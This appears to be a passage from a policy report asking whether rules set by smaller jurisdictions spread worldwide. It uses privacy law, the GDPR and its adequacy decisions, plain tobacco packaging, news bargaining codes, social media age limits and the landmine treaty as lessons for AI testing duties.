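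Copying requires a foreign legislature or ministry to act. Bradford says EU laws appeal to other governments because they are detailed and available in many languages, and because the EU offers help implementing them. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, even China has drawn on EU laws about chemicals, hazardous substances and the labelling of genetically modified food. An institute can write guidance good enough to copy, but a copied law may still have little effect. More than a dozen countries followed the EU's 1985 directive on product liability, which produced few significant court cases even in Europe.

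Finally, a government can attach conditions to something another country wants. The EU does this most openly with countries that hope to join it. It also issues adequacy decisions, which let personal data flow freely to countries that protect it well enough. An institute has nothing comparable to offer or withhold. Conditions are also the most criticized as undemocratic. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) objects that rules spread through market-access conditions reach people who had no say in them and may not suit local circumstances. Kenya or India could make that complaint about European AI rules, and countries outside a coalition of middle powers could make it about the coalition's rules.

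### Is the market really responsible?

Most critics accept that market access can spread a strict rule but doubt that it happens often. One objection concerns rules about how companies make a product. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, quoted by Vogel and Kagan, observed that steel from a polluting furnace is indistinguishable from steel made with the most expensive emission controls. A producer can therefore export its steel and keep its dirty furnace wherever the law allows. In one exception, the EU strengthened rules abroad, especially in Canada, by threatening to ban fur from animals caught in leg-hold traps.

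A duty to test an AI model resembles a rule about how a product is made, because testing may leave the model unchanged. The duty protects people in other countries only if the developer changes the model, or its release, in response to the results.

Another objection is that politics explains much of the spread of rules that is credited to markets. German carmakers were already building cleaner cars for the American market in the 1980s, which strengthened their government's support for stricter European standards. But the standards spread across Europe because European institutions imposed them. Companies that lobby for stricter rules at home also tend to favour whatever rule they already meet, especially if it burdens their rivals.

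Exporters may not press their own governments to adopt EU rules as often as Bradford says. Siegmann and Anderljung found such lobbying demonstrated for only one EU measure, an environmental management and audit scheme, although they say it is common with American and Californian rules. A rule could therefore become a de facto standard without entering another country's law.

Similar laws can also arise independently. Holzinger and Knill include "independent problem-solving" among the reasons why countries' policies converge in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (2005). Two governments that face the same smog may well adopt the same remedy, and Siegmann and Anderljung concede that it is hard to distinguish such independent choices from European influence.

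Perkins and Neumayer found that developing countries that export cars and parts to places with strict emission rules have stricter rules themselves. This is better evidence that trade spreads rules than a resemblance between two laws, because there is no obvious reason why general concern about smog would depend on where a country exports. The finding is still a correlation, and they chose cars because they expected the effect to be especially strong there.

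The effect may not extend far beyond such cases. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, studied what American states' environmental rules cost industry between 1977 and 1994. They found that California had at most a minor influence on other states, and even its immediate neighbours did not appear to follow its lead.

Scholars also dispute what happens when the largest powers disagree. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that rival standards then emerge and each power seeks allies for its own. Bradford replies that, where the five conditions hold, companies adopt the stricter rule whatever the other power prefers. If Bradford is right, a strict European rule could spread even while the United States rejects it, but a country whose market is too small is unlikely to spread its own rules this way.

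Looser rules elsewhere can still weaken a strict rule's global influence by raising the extra cost of following it worldwide. In the invented example, worldwide compliance cost 50 on top of what other governments already required. If those governments dropped some of their requirements, the extra cost might rise to 65, because more of the work would be required only by the strict market. Keeping two versions, at 60, would then be cheaper, even though the strict market hadn't changed its rule.

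## What does the spread of privacy law show?

People who argue that one jurisdiction's rule can become everybody's usually cite privacy law. The first privacy laws came from places smaller than many of today's middle powers, and most countries now have one. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, many American websites rewrote their privacy policies even for Americans, whom the regulation doesn't protect. Researchers have measured much of this, and their evidence, which is better than the evidence for cars or chemicals, suggests that privacy laws have spread much further than the practices they require.

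### From one German state to a European regulation

The German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in October 1970. It covered computer files that the state's own authorities kept, and it created a commissioner to supervise them, so Hesse needed no power over companies or foreigners. West Germany adopted a federal law in 1977. *Privacy Law and History* (2013), from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, describes the strong public reaction to a German census with more than 150 questions. The government also wanted to use the answers to update local resident registers.

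Sweden passed the first national privacy law in May 1973, after a press debate about its 1970 census. Under the law, nobody could set up or keep a computerised file on individuals without permission from a new regulator, the Data Inspection Board (Data Inspection Board of Sweden, *The Data Act 1973*, English text, 1996). Sending such data abroad also required the board's approval. France followed with its own law in 1978.

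Companies now faced the prospect of different rules in every country, and this concern led the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, to issue guidelines in 1980. A group led by the Australian judge Michael Kirby drafted them. The guidelines are non-binding. They set out eight principles, such as limiting what organisations collect and letting people see and correct their records, and ask governments not to block data flows without good reason. The United States accepted the guidelines, and an American government committee had proposed similar principles in 1973, so small countries were not imposing the idea on an unwilling great power.

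The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, put similar principles into a treaty, Convention 108, in 1981. Sweden ratified it first, and it took effect in 1985 once five countries had joined. Countries outside Europe can join, and Uruguay became the first to do so in 2013.

Some EU members still had no privacy law in the late 1980s. In 1989 the French regulator let Fiat send staff records from France to Italy only after the company promised in a contract to follow French rules there. A single market could hardly work if data transfers needed contracts like this. The EU's 1995 directive required every member to pass a similar privacy law, and it generally barred companies from sending personal data to countries outside the EU that did not protect it adequately.

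The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) explains that the directive had applied to foreign companies only if they used equipment in the EU. The GDPR applies to any company that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour. Maximum fines, which had ranged from €12,000 to €600,000 depending on the country, rose to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

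| Step | Who took it | Whom it bound | Why others followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse's law, 1970 | One German state | Its own authorities | Its example |
| Sweden's Data Act, 1973 | A country of eight million | Anyone keeping computer files on people in Sweden | Its example, and its control over data leaving the country |
| OECD guidelines, 1980 | 24 governments, including the United States | Nobody | A shared wish to keep data moving |
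| Convention 108, 1981 | The Council of Europe | Countries that ratified it | The same wish, now with legal force |
| EU directive, 1995 | 15 member states | Members, and companies sending data abroad | Access to European data |
| GDPR, 2018 | 28 member states | Companies serving or monitoring people in the EU | Access to European data and customers, and large fines |

Before 1995, privacy law spread without the backing of a large market. The international drafters could draw on working laws in Hesse and Sweden, and governments had a reason to agree because national laws created problems for data crossing borders. But the guidelines and the convention gave a company in California little reason to change its practices. The EU's ban on data transfers and the GDPR's fines gave it a stronger reason, and both depended on the size of the EU's market.

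### How many countries have a privacy law?

By March 2025, 172 countries had a data privacy law, according to the Australian legal scholar Greenleaf in *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws*. Countries have adopted these laws at an average rate of 3.3 a year since Sweden's law, and 5.4 a year since 2020.

Greenleaf collects the texts of national laws in a public database and lists each country under the year in which it first passed one. To count, a law must contain a basic set of principles, roughly those of the OECD guidelines or Convention 108, and some official means of enforcing them. The count treats some self-governing territories, such as Hong Kong, as countries. It records whether a legislature passed a law, which is little evidence of whether anyone obeys it.

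Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey's *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries* reports a lower total, taken from a directory that the IAPP maintains. The directory lists comprehensive laws in effect, which probably explains most of the gap.

In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf concludes for the first time that revisions of existing privacy laws matter more than new laws. Only twelve countries joined the list of those with such laws in 2023 and 2024. Some revisions openly follow the GDPR. According to CEPA, a think tank that maps the GDPR's spread, Albania replaced its 2008 law in December 2024 and stated that the new one was aligned with the EU's. CEPA says governments choose the European model because many share Europe's concerns and because they want data to keep flowing to and from Europe. Only the need for data flows gives Europe leverage over these governments.

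### How an adequacy decision works

The EU uses that leverage through adequacy decisions. Without one, a company that wants to send personal data out of the EU usually has to add safeguards such as standard contract clauses, which MediaLaws' *Brazil and EU mutual adequacy decisions* describes as a source of complexity. With one, the data can flow as if it were staying inside the EU. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

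1. The European Commission examines the country's privacy law, its regulator, and the limits on its government's access to data. The two sides often negotiate changes at this stage.
2. The Commission publishes a draft decision.
3. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the national regulators, gives an opinion.
4. The member states vote on the draft.
5. The Commission adopts the decision and reviews it at least every four years.

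The country's protection has to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, so it needn't copy the GDPR word for word.

Brazil is the newest case. The Commission started the formal procedure on 5 September 2025, the board gave its opinion on 4 November, and the decision took effect on 28 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commission implementing decision on the adequate level of protection of personal data*. The board pointed to how closely Brazil's law aligns with the GDPR, according to Kanstinger's *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards* (2026), and Brazil issued a matching decision about the EU. The procedure took under five months, but Brazil had passed its privacy law in 2018.

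Japan got its adequacy decision from the EU in January 2019, after about two years of talks. Its privacy law fell short of the GDPR on some points, and instead of changing the law for everyone, Japan adopted supplementary rules for data that arrives from the EU. A Japanese company may therefore have to treat a French customer's records more carefully than a Japanese customer's. Japan recognised the EU's rules in return. Bargains like this are one reason to doubt the usual picture of the EU as a "privacy cop" that acts alone and relies on its market power. *Global Data Privacy* (Schwartz, 2019) disputes that picture.

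South Korea had to change more. The EU doubted that the country's privacy regulator was independent enough, and in 2020 South Korea amended its law to strengthen the regulator. The Commission adopted its adequacy decision in December 2021. The reform benefited Koreans as well as Europeans, so the Korean case seems to be better evidence that adequacy can change how a country governs itself.

The United States has never passed a general federal privacy law, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down special arrangements for sending data there, in 2015 and 2020. After the second ruling, President Biden signed an executive order in 2022 that limited American surveillance and created a body to hear Europeans' complaints. The EU approved a new arrangement the next year. This is one of the few cases in which a great power changed its own rules to satisfy a foreign privacy law. The change took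 two court defeats and the threat of losing European data. Because it was made by executive order, a later president can revoke it.

Data seems to go mostly where the EU's adequacy decisions allow. In *RegTrack*, Prasad, Vora and colleagues (2026) visited 743 popular websites from eight locations and traced the requests those sites sent to advertising and tracking companies. For visitors in France, Germany and Ireland, 89 to 91 per cent of the requests stayed in the European Economic Area or went to countries with an adequacy decision. A server's location can't prove that a transfer was legal, though, and the study doesn't show where the requests went before the decisions existed.

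### Are the copied laws enforced?

Brazil, India, Singapore, South Africa and South Korea all require websites to get consent before they track visitors, much as the EU does. In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) measured tracking in practice by visiting the same 525 globally popular sites from servers in ten countries. They recorded 50.5 per cent fewer connections to trackers when visiting from the two EU countries, Germany and Spain, than when visiting from the other eight.

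Help Net Security's article on the study, *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it*, reports that a visit from Germany set off an average of 4.2 tracker connections per site, compared with 11.7 for a visit from California. California lets companies track people until they object. The laws of Brazil and the other four countries forbid this, yet their results were closer to California's than to Germany's. In South Korea, 75.9 per cent of the most popular local sites contacted at least one tracker, and only 1.8 per cent showed a cookie banner.

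Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. By March 2026, EU regulators had issued 833 fines, worth about €3 billion, for processing data without a sufficient legal basis. Brazil had mostly punished data breaches, and the researchers found no major enforcement actions in India, Singapore or South Africa. South Korea's investigation of Meta had cost the company about $15 million, but the country had not pursued websites broadly.

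This explanation is plausible but hard to test with ten countries. The only two with strong enforcement are in the EU, which also has a separate law on cookies and a longer history of privacy regulation. Any of these could contribute. A connection to a tracker also shows only that a site could have shared data, since the recipient may discard it.

The Commission has issued adequacy decisions for both South Korea and Brazil, yet websites in both countries track people about as freely as if the law allowed it. These findings don't contradict each other, because an adequacy decision looks at the whole legal system, of which web tracking is a small part. But a government can evidently obtain an adequacy decision without much changing how websites track its citizens.

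Enforcement is uneven within Europe too. Decarolis and Firullo find in *Unlocking growth* that national regulators interpret the GDPR differently and supervise companies with different intensity. Other countries copied a law that Europe itself had not fully put into practice.

### What companies did for people outside Europe

Four days before the GDPR took effect, Microsoft announced that it would extend the regulation's main rights to consumers worldwide, including the right to see, correct and delete their data. Supporters of the Brussels effect theory predict this outcome.

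Facebook also offered essentially the same privacy policy everywhere, but before the deadline it moved users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East from its Irish subsidiary to its American parent. The GDPR protects anyone whose data a company in the EU handles, wherever that person lives, so those users would have had enforceable European rights if they had stayed with the Irish company. After the move they had Facebook's promises but no European regulator to complain to. Some commentators thought this was the main purpose of the move.

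American regulators can punish a company that breaks the promises in its privacy policy, but the company can also rewrite the policy. Facebook's handling of consent for face recognition was part of the case it settled with the regulators for $5 billion in 2019.

Most other companies gave Americans less than Microsoft did, according to Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022). Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites, in most cases weekly, from November 2017 to October 2019. Around the time the GDPR took effect, the policies that American visitors saw grew by about 17 per cent on average, compared with 60 per cent for European sites.

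A policy's length is a poor measure of the rights it grants, so Frankenreiter also had people score a sample of policies on nine GDPR requirements, such as a right to have data erased. By October 2018, 52 of 150 American sites met most of the nine for European users, but only 10 did so for Americans. Amazon changed its European policies but not its American one. Pinterest showed everyone the same text, which reserved some of the rights for Europeans.

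The cost of keeping two versions doesn't explain the exceptions well. If it did, sites with many European visitors would have been more likely to extend the rights to everyone, and large sites less likely, because they can spread the cost of a second system over more users. Among the 70 sites that had improved their policies for at least some users, the share of European visitors made no clear difference, and larger sites were more likely to treat everyone alike. Dating and adult sites, whose customers have obvious reasons to care about privacy, were also more likely to do so. Frankenreiter suspects that reputation and customer demand matter more than cost, or that the largest companies hoped to head off regulation at home.

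Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) are more optimistic in *Filling the Void*. They compared what companies told American and European users before and after the GDPR, and found that 75 per cent used the same privacy policy for both. Their results fit the theory that keeping two standards is expensive for a company. According to *Catching Spills*, NYU Law's interview with the two researchers, the sample was 177 companies, and having an office in the EU was the best predictor that a company would give Americans European-style terms. Marotta-Wurgler suggests that European staff may persuade their American colleagues to take the GDPR seriously.

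Peukert and colleagues studied what websites did rather than what companies promised in their privacy policies. When someone opens a web page, it often contacts other companies' servers for advertising, statistics or video, and each contact can pass on data about the visitor. The researchers counted these contacts on 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018.

Immediately after the GDPR took effect, European websites with European audiences contacted 7.6 per cent fewer outside domains. Websites outside the EU with audiences outside it, to which the regulation doesn't apply, contacted 2.2 per cent fewer. The number of outside domains that set cookies fell by 10.4 per cent for the first group and 3.1 per cent for the second.

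The drop outside the EU is real but small. The average site in that group contacted about 15 outside domains, so a 2.2 per cent drop is about a third of one domain. The drop had also disappeared by November, when these sites were contacting more outside domains than just before the GDPR.

### Why the studies disagree

The widest gap is between the 75 per cent of companies that used one policy for everyone and the 10 sites in 150 that gave Americans most of the European rights. Both figures can be true, because a company can show everyone the same policy but give only Europeans all the rights in it. Pinterest did this, so its policy would count as identical in the first study and as discriminating in the second. The samples also differ, since Frankenreiter studied some of the most visited websites in the United States, and Marotta-Wurgler and Davis looked at companies from a range of markets.

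Peukert and colleagues found most of their changes among less popular websites, whereas in Frankenreiter's sample the larger sites extended rights. These findings are compatible. A small site can quickly drop an advertising tool, perhaps because it is unsure whether the GDPR applies, but it may never write a policy that promises Americans anything. Neither study had a group of websites that the GDPR could not have affected, so both rely on the timing of the changes to link them to the law.

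Later measurements support the sceptics. In 2026, 28 per cent of the globally popular sites that Yu and colleagues visited showed a cookie banner in all ten countries, the pattern expected from a Brussels effect. About as many showed none anywhere. The rest showed one only in some countries, and most of these did so only in Germany and Spain. The researchers call the result a "Brussels shield", because it protects Europeans but leaves protection elsewhere unchanged.

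Prasad and colleagues show that websites can do this precisely. Seen from France, sites contacted an average of 9.3 advertising and tracking domains before the visitor clicked on a cookie banner, and 33.9 after the visitor accepted. From Ohio, the figures were 48.5 and 56.2. The visitor's apparent location mattered much more than where the site kept its servers. Websites can look up that location automatically, so the equivalent of the second version in the invented example costs little, and a large market's rules then protect mainly its own residents.

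Together, the studies suggest that the GDPR led a few very large companies to extend substantial rights worldwide and many others to make minor or temporary changes. Many websites reserved their stronger protections for Europeans, including 58 of the 150 American sites whose policies were manually reviewed for Frankenreiter's study.

### What nobody has traced to the EU

In the United States, more than half the states had proposed broad privacy bills or set up task forces by August 2019, and many people credited the GDPR for this. *Catalyzing Privacy Law* (McGeveran 2019) argues that the catalyst was instead California's 2018 privacy law, which follows an American approach to privacy. California's drafters knew about the GDPR, so the EU may have had some indirect influence, but it is very hard to measure.

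The worldwide count has the same problem, since nobody has shown how many of the 172 countries would have passed a law anyway. Many of their laws, like the GDPR, draw on the OECD guidelines and Convention 108, so any resemblance to the EU's rules may come from those earlier texts.

Changes in companies' conduct also have possible causes other than the GDPR. In March 2018, two months before it took effect, newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. But Peukert and colleagues found that websites cut their connections to Facebook much more after the GDPR than after the scandal. A further fall in tracking cookies after October 2018, both inside and outside the EU, is harder to explain. It followed new versions of Apple's and Mozilla's browsers that blocked many such cookies. The tool used to measure the cookies didn't run on those browsers,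 so websites or their suppliers must have changed something themselves, but the GDPR may have had little to do with it.

### Side effects, and second thoughts in Europe

The GDPR may have strengthened the companies it was supposed to restrain. After it took effect, Google served fewer websites, but its competitors lost more. Google's share of the market for outside web services rose by about 0.3 percentage points from 29.7 per cent, and a standard index of market concentration rose by 1.7 per cent. Peukert and colleagues cite another study, limited to the top websites in each country, which found that concentration rose by 17 per cent. One likely reason is that a website shares responsibility for its suppliers' violations, so a large supplier with many lawyers looks safer.

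Decarolis and Firullo cite other researchers who found that fewer new mobile apps appeared and that European firms attracted less investment. They also say that users have gained less than the law promises, partly because constant requests for consent wear people down.

Kommerskollegium, Sweden's trade agency, recommends revising the GDPR, partly because the EU's share of the world economy is shrinking. Its report *The GDPR and International Trade* (2025) credits the regulation with increasing trust and influencing privacy standards worldwide, but finds that the GDPR has also made moving data across borders harder and reduced European companies' productivity.

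IAPP's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* reports that the Commission has proposed significant reforms to the regulation, nearly ten years after it passed. The Commission proposed them in November 2025, together with the delays to the AI Act. They would narrow what counts as personal data in some cases, require companies to report fewer data breaches, and make it easier to use personal data to train AI.

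If the proposals to loosen the GDPR become law, the laws modelled on it elsewhere won't change automatically. Brazil would keep its statute until its own legislature amended it. But the EU decides whether another country's privacy protections are adequate by comparing them with its own current requirements, so a looser GDPR would make it easier for other countries to qualify. Governments that adopted strict rules mainly to win EU approval would then have less reason to keep them.

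### What the early movers had

Small jurisdictions influenced privacy law mostly through example and drafting, and slowly. The OECD guidelines came ten years after Hesse's law, the EU directive came after 25, and the GDPR took effect after 48. The technology also changed slowly enough for this to work. In 1973 a Swedish regulator could ask to be told about each computerised file because there were few computers, and most of them belonged to governments and large companies inside the country. That approach stopped working once computers became cheap. Sweden, the first country to pass a national privacy law, replaced its Data Act in 1998 with a law that followed the EU directive. Other features of the early laws lasted, including an independent regulator and a person's right to see their own record.

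Those early regulators also had legal powers that most AI safety institutes lack. Sweden's could refuse a file and France's could stop a transfer, so foreign companies had to deal with them even though neither country was especially large. The French regulator used this power to block a transfer by Fiat, and it didn't need to know how the company's computers worked to do so.

Finally, the first movers belonged to or later joined a bloc that could spread their rules. Germany and France were already in the European Community when it began work on a directive, and Sweden joined the EU in 1995, the year the directive passed. Australia, Canada and Kenya could do what Sweden did in 1973, but they have no equivalent bloc of several hundred million people ready to adopt their rules and enforce them against companies abroad.

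## What happened when smaller states moved first in other fields?

Australia has no large bloc to adopt and enforce its rules. Even so, since 2011 it has been the first country to ban branding on cigarette packs, to make digital platforms bargain with publishers over news, and to set a national minimum age of 16 for social media. In 1997 Canada led a coalition that banned landmines without the United States, China or Russia. Other governments followed in all four cases, but companies mostly changed only what each country's law required, and neither the United States nor mainland China has adopted any of the four rules nationally.

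### Plain cigarette packs

Australia passed its Tobacco Plain Packaging Act in late 2011, and shops had to comply from December 2012. The law banned logos, brand colours and promotional text on packs. Brand names had to appear in a standard typeface, beside large pictures of what smoking does to the body.

Tobacco companies lost first in Australia's own courts. Four manufacturers challenged the plain-packaging law in the High Court, which accepted in 2012 that the law made their trademarks almost worthless. The court still upheld it because the government had regulated the trademarks without acquiring them, according to the O'Neill Institute, a health-law centre at Georgetown University.

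Philip Morris also brought a claim under an investment treaty between Australia and Hong Kong. It wanted Australia to scrap the law or pay at least US$4.2 billion, according to Packaging News. The tribunal dismissed the claim in December 2015 without ruling on the law itself. It found that the company had reorganised its Asian subsidiaries to gain the treaty's protection when it could already foresee the dispute. Australia still paid about A$12 million in legal fees, because Philip Morris had to repay only half of the A$23 million total, according to IAReporter's *Final costs details are released in Philip Morris v. Australia*.

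Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia challenged Australia's plain-packaging law for tobacco at the World Trade Organization (WTO). *Australia*, the WTO's official case summary, records that a panel rejected their complaints in June 2018 and that the Appellate Body upheld the result in June 2020. The judges found that a trademark owner has a right to stop others from using the mark but no right to use it. By the time of the final ruling, Australian shops had been selling plain packs for more than seven years.

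Several countries passed plain-packaging rules before Australia had won all its cases, so the dates only partly support the usual account that others waited for it to win. Ireland and the United Kingdom passed theirs in March 2015, before the investment tribunal had ruled, and at least five more countries did so before the WTO panel ruled, according to a list kept by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an American advocacy group. By then Australia had won only in its own High Court or, at most, there and in the investment case brought by Philip Morris.

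Other countries were more cautious. New Zealand took 53 months to complete its law, compared with 18 for Australia and 22 for Ireland, the University of Otago reports, although its officials had said since at least 2014 that the plan complied with trade rules. Uruguay's health minister announced a plain packaging law on 13 July 2016, five days after the country defeated a Philip Morris claim over its other packaging rules, according to Jenkins, Scollo and Greenhalgh (2019), in *11A.6 International flow-on effects*. Turkey, Saudi Arabia, Uruguay and Israel adopted their laws within seven months of the WTO panel's report. Turkey and Uruguay had been preparing theirs for years, so the ruling probably removed an obstacle rather than giving them the idea.

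By October 2025, 27 countries and territories had adopted plain packaging and 14 more were working on it, according to the Canadian Cancer Society's *Cigarette Package Health Warnings* (2025). 香港商報's *香煙產品統一包裝設計法例明年3月生效 違規最高罰5萬元* (2026) reports that Hong Kong's rules take effect in March 2027. The link to Australia extends to specific design details. Israel, for example, requires the same drab brown, Pantone 448C, that Australia had chosen.

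The companies kept selling cigarettes in all these countries and printed plain packs only for the places that required them. The Canadian Cancer Society notes that a single factory often makes packs with and without picture warnings, depending on where they are going. Companies can therefore change the packs for one market almost without affecting the others, and the rule spread because governments copied it. The exceptions are two tiny markets, Monaco and the Cook Islands, which have no such law of their own but get the same packs as France and New Zealand respectively.

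Australia's willingness to pay for years of litigation made the biggest difference, because later governments could use its legal victories. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty also helped, since its guidelines recommend that members consider plain packs. Even so, countries that copied the law didn't always introduce plain packs promptly. Georgia planned to introduce them in January 2018 but didn't do so until April 2025.

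A duty to test AI models could spread in the same way. A few large foreign companies sell similar products everywhere, and a government that drafts a workable rule and defends it in court makes the next government's job easier. Enforcement would be harder than for plain cigarette packs, though, because an inspector can't tell whether a developer tested a model properly just by looking at the product.

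### Payment for news

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of February 2021 lets the treasurer designate a digital platform that carries news. A designated platform must bargain with publishers over payment, and if they can't agree, an arbitrator picks one side's final offer. Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia. Facebook blocked news there for about a week and restored it after the government agreed to consider a platform's existing deals before designating it.

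Both companies then signed deals with publishers, together worth an estimated A$200 million or more a year. The treasurer never designated either company, so the threat of designation was enough to make them pay. But Meta, Facebook's owner, easily escaped that threat in March 2024 by announcing that it would not renew its Australian deals. That December, the government proposed a new charge on platforms that refused to pay publishers.

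Canada followed in 2023 with the Online News Act, part of a strategy that *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* (Geist, 2026) calls "making web giants pay". Geist, a Canadian law professor, is a long-standing critic of the law. The Act applied to large platforms without a minister having to designate them, so Meta could not avoid it by signing a few deals, as it had in Australia. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram across Canada in August 2023. Google negotiated instead, and agreed to pay about C$100 million a year in return for an exemption from bargaining with each publisher.

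Google paid publishers' representatives C$102 million for the second year in January 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers. Google is now the only platform subject to the law, and it must also pay the regulator's enforcement costs. A group of local television stations has asked the regulator to make Meta bargain too, arguing that their news still appears on its platforms.

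*Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook's news blackout remains* (Murray, 2026) reported that Meta's block on news in Canada was still in place in early November 2026, more than three years after it began. An article in the Canadian magazine Policy Options (2026) called for the law's repeal and argued that short videos and influencers' commentary have largely replaced reported news in Canadians' feeds. The law was supposed to support journalism, but on Meta's platforms it has mostly made journalism harder to find.

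American pressure has since weakened the Canadian government's position. In January 2026 the government had "no intention" of changing the law, according to *Ottawa won't change Online News Act, despite U.S. objections* (Osman and Patriquin, 2026). In August the US trade representative said that a trade deal with Canada would include "digital trade alignment", Geist recounts. The talks then collapsed. In November reports emerged that Ottawa had been close to exempting Meta before the collapse. In its letter *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), Unifor, a large Canadian union, urged the government not to revive the idea.

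The culture minister, Marc Miller, has refused to discuss any talks with Meta, but he has conceded that this law and a related one on streaming services "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped they would" (MediaPolicy.ca, *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*, 2026). Canada's 2026 budget provides about C$1.5 billion of public money for culture and news, which Geist describes as taxpayers paying in place of the platforms. *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Politico interview according to which Meta expects trade talks to settle the matter and hopes to restore news by the end of the year.

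The two companies responded differently to the same law mainly because their products differ. People use search engines to find things, including news, so removing news would have damaged Google's main product. Meta said that news made up less than 3 per cent of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. It could drop news and keep its Canadian users and advertisers, so rather than comply or leave the market entirely, it left only the part that the law covered.

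An AI developer could similarly keep its chatbot on sale in a small country and withhold only the newest model, or only the feature that triggers a testing duty. Whether it would do so depends on the cost of complying. A news law requires payments every year and encourages other countries to demand them too. A test costs much less, and once a developer has run it for one government, it can give the results to others almost for free. Withholding a product would therefore be less attractive under a testing duty than under a news law, unless the government could also block a release or demand expensive changes.

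### A minimum age for social media

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required the largest social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep people under 16 from having accounts. A company that fails to can be fined up to A$49.5 million, while children and parents face no penalty. Australia was the first country with such a rule, but the US state of Florida had passed a ban on accounts for children under 14 eight months before Australia's parliament acted. Lawsuits delayed Florida's ban.

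The companies objected but stayed. Reddit challenged the law in the High Court in December 2025, while the main platforms began closing accounts. Meta says it closed 1.5 million teenage accounts in the first year, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*. That is more than the roughly 1.3 million Australians aged 12 to 15, although many children have several accounts and some of those affected were younger.

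But in surveys, over 80 per cent of Australia's teenagers were still on social media three months into the ban, according to eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (The News International, 2026) reports that the study had more than 4,000 participants and that weak age checks had let most under-16s keep their accounts. A separate study found that 85 per cent of 12- to 15-year-olds were still using social media after six months. The government now wants tougher enforcement, according to *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026).

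These figures are compatible with Meta's, because a child who loses an account can open another, borrow a sibling's, or watch videos without logging in. Australian Herald's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* reports that many children used alternative or shared accounts, though many also still had their own. The surveys measure whether children use the platforms at all, so they could miss a fall in the hours children spend there. But they show better than a count of closed accounts whether the platforms are keeping children out. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that eSafety found no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots, which some had feared the ban would increase.

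Other governments started copying the rule before anyone could know whether it worked. Denmark and Malaysia announced similar plans in November 2025, a month before the Australian rule took effect. In June 2026, Canada's government introduced a bill that includes a social media ban for children. Geist argues that the ban would add to the harm done by the news law, because young Canadians turned to TikTok and YouTube for news after Meta blocked it. France adopted a ban for under-15s, but its Constitutional Council struck it down, according to the title of a November 2026 episode of Geist's podcast.

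The American response has come from politicians as well as companies. In November 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked Australia's eSafety commissioner to testify, arguing that her powers threatened Americans' freedom of speech. He objected mainly to her orders to remove content, but his request was also a warning to other countries that American politicians may treat a regulator's actions against American platforms as a dispute with the United States.

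Australia's advantage was a simple, popular rule that other politicians could easily adopt. The rule's weakness is that it requires "reasonable steps" but leaves the method to the companies, much as many AI rules let developers choose their own tests. In both fields, a company can report activity, such as accounts closed or tests completed, that reveals little about the result. eSafety checked the result by surveying children, without the platforms' cooperation. An AI safety institute can likewise test a public model independently, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased one.

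### The landmine treaty

Anti-personnel mines keep killing civilians for decades after a war. In the mid-1990s, UN disarmament talks failed to produce a ban because they required consensus, which let any country block one. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a complete ban. Together with a coalition of charities that had campaigned for a ban since 1992, Canada, Norway, Austria, South Africa and other middle powers led the negotiations outside the UN's usual forum.

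The United States joined the final talks on a landmine ban in Oslo in September 1997 and asked for an exception for the mines that protected South Korea. The other countries refused, and the United States did not sign. China and Russia stayed out too. In December, 122 governments signed a treaty that bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines and allows no reservations. It took effect in March 1999, and more than 160 countries eventually joined. They have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines.

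The treaty seems to have influenced some countries that never joined. Open trade in anti-personnel mines almost ended, and many non-members stopped producing them. In 2014 President Obama limited American use to the Korean peninsula, which brought the United States close to the treaty's terms. But some of the restraint had other causes. The United States had banned exports of these mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, and its forces had hardly used them since the 1991 Gulf War.

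That restraint was also easy to reverse. President Trump lifted Obama's limits in 2020. President Biden restored them in 2022 but sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024. Russia has laid huge numbers of mines across Ukraine since its full-scale invasion in 2022.

In 2025 the threat from Russia also began to drive members out of the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that year. The three Baltic states left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland left early in 2026. A country at war remains bound until the conflict ends, so Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for. The five countries that left are a small share of the membership, but they all border Russia (Poland and Lithuania only at its Kaliningrad region) and were among the members most likely to want mines.

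The coalition to ban anti-personnel mines succeeded in 1997 because it chose a forum where no great power had a veto, and because most armies could manage without the mines. Its members also had their own mines to give up, so a ban among themselves would achieve something even if nobody else joined.

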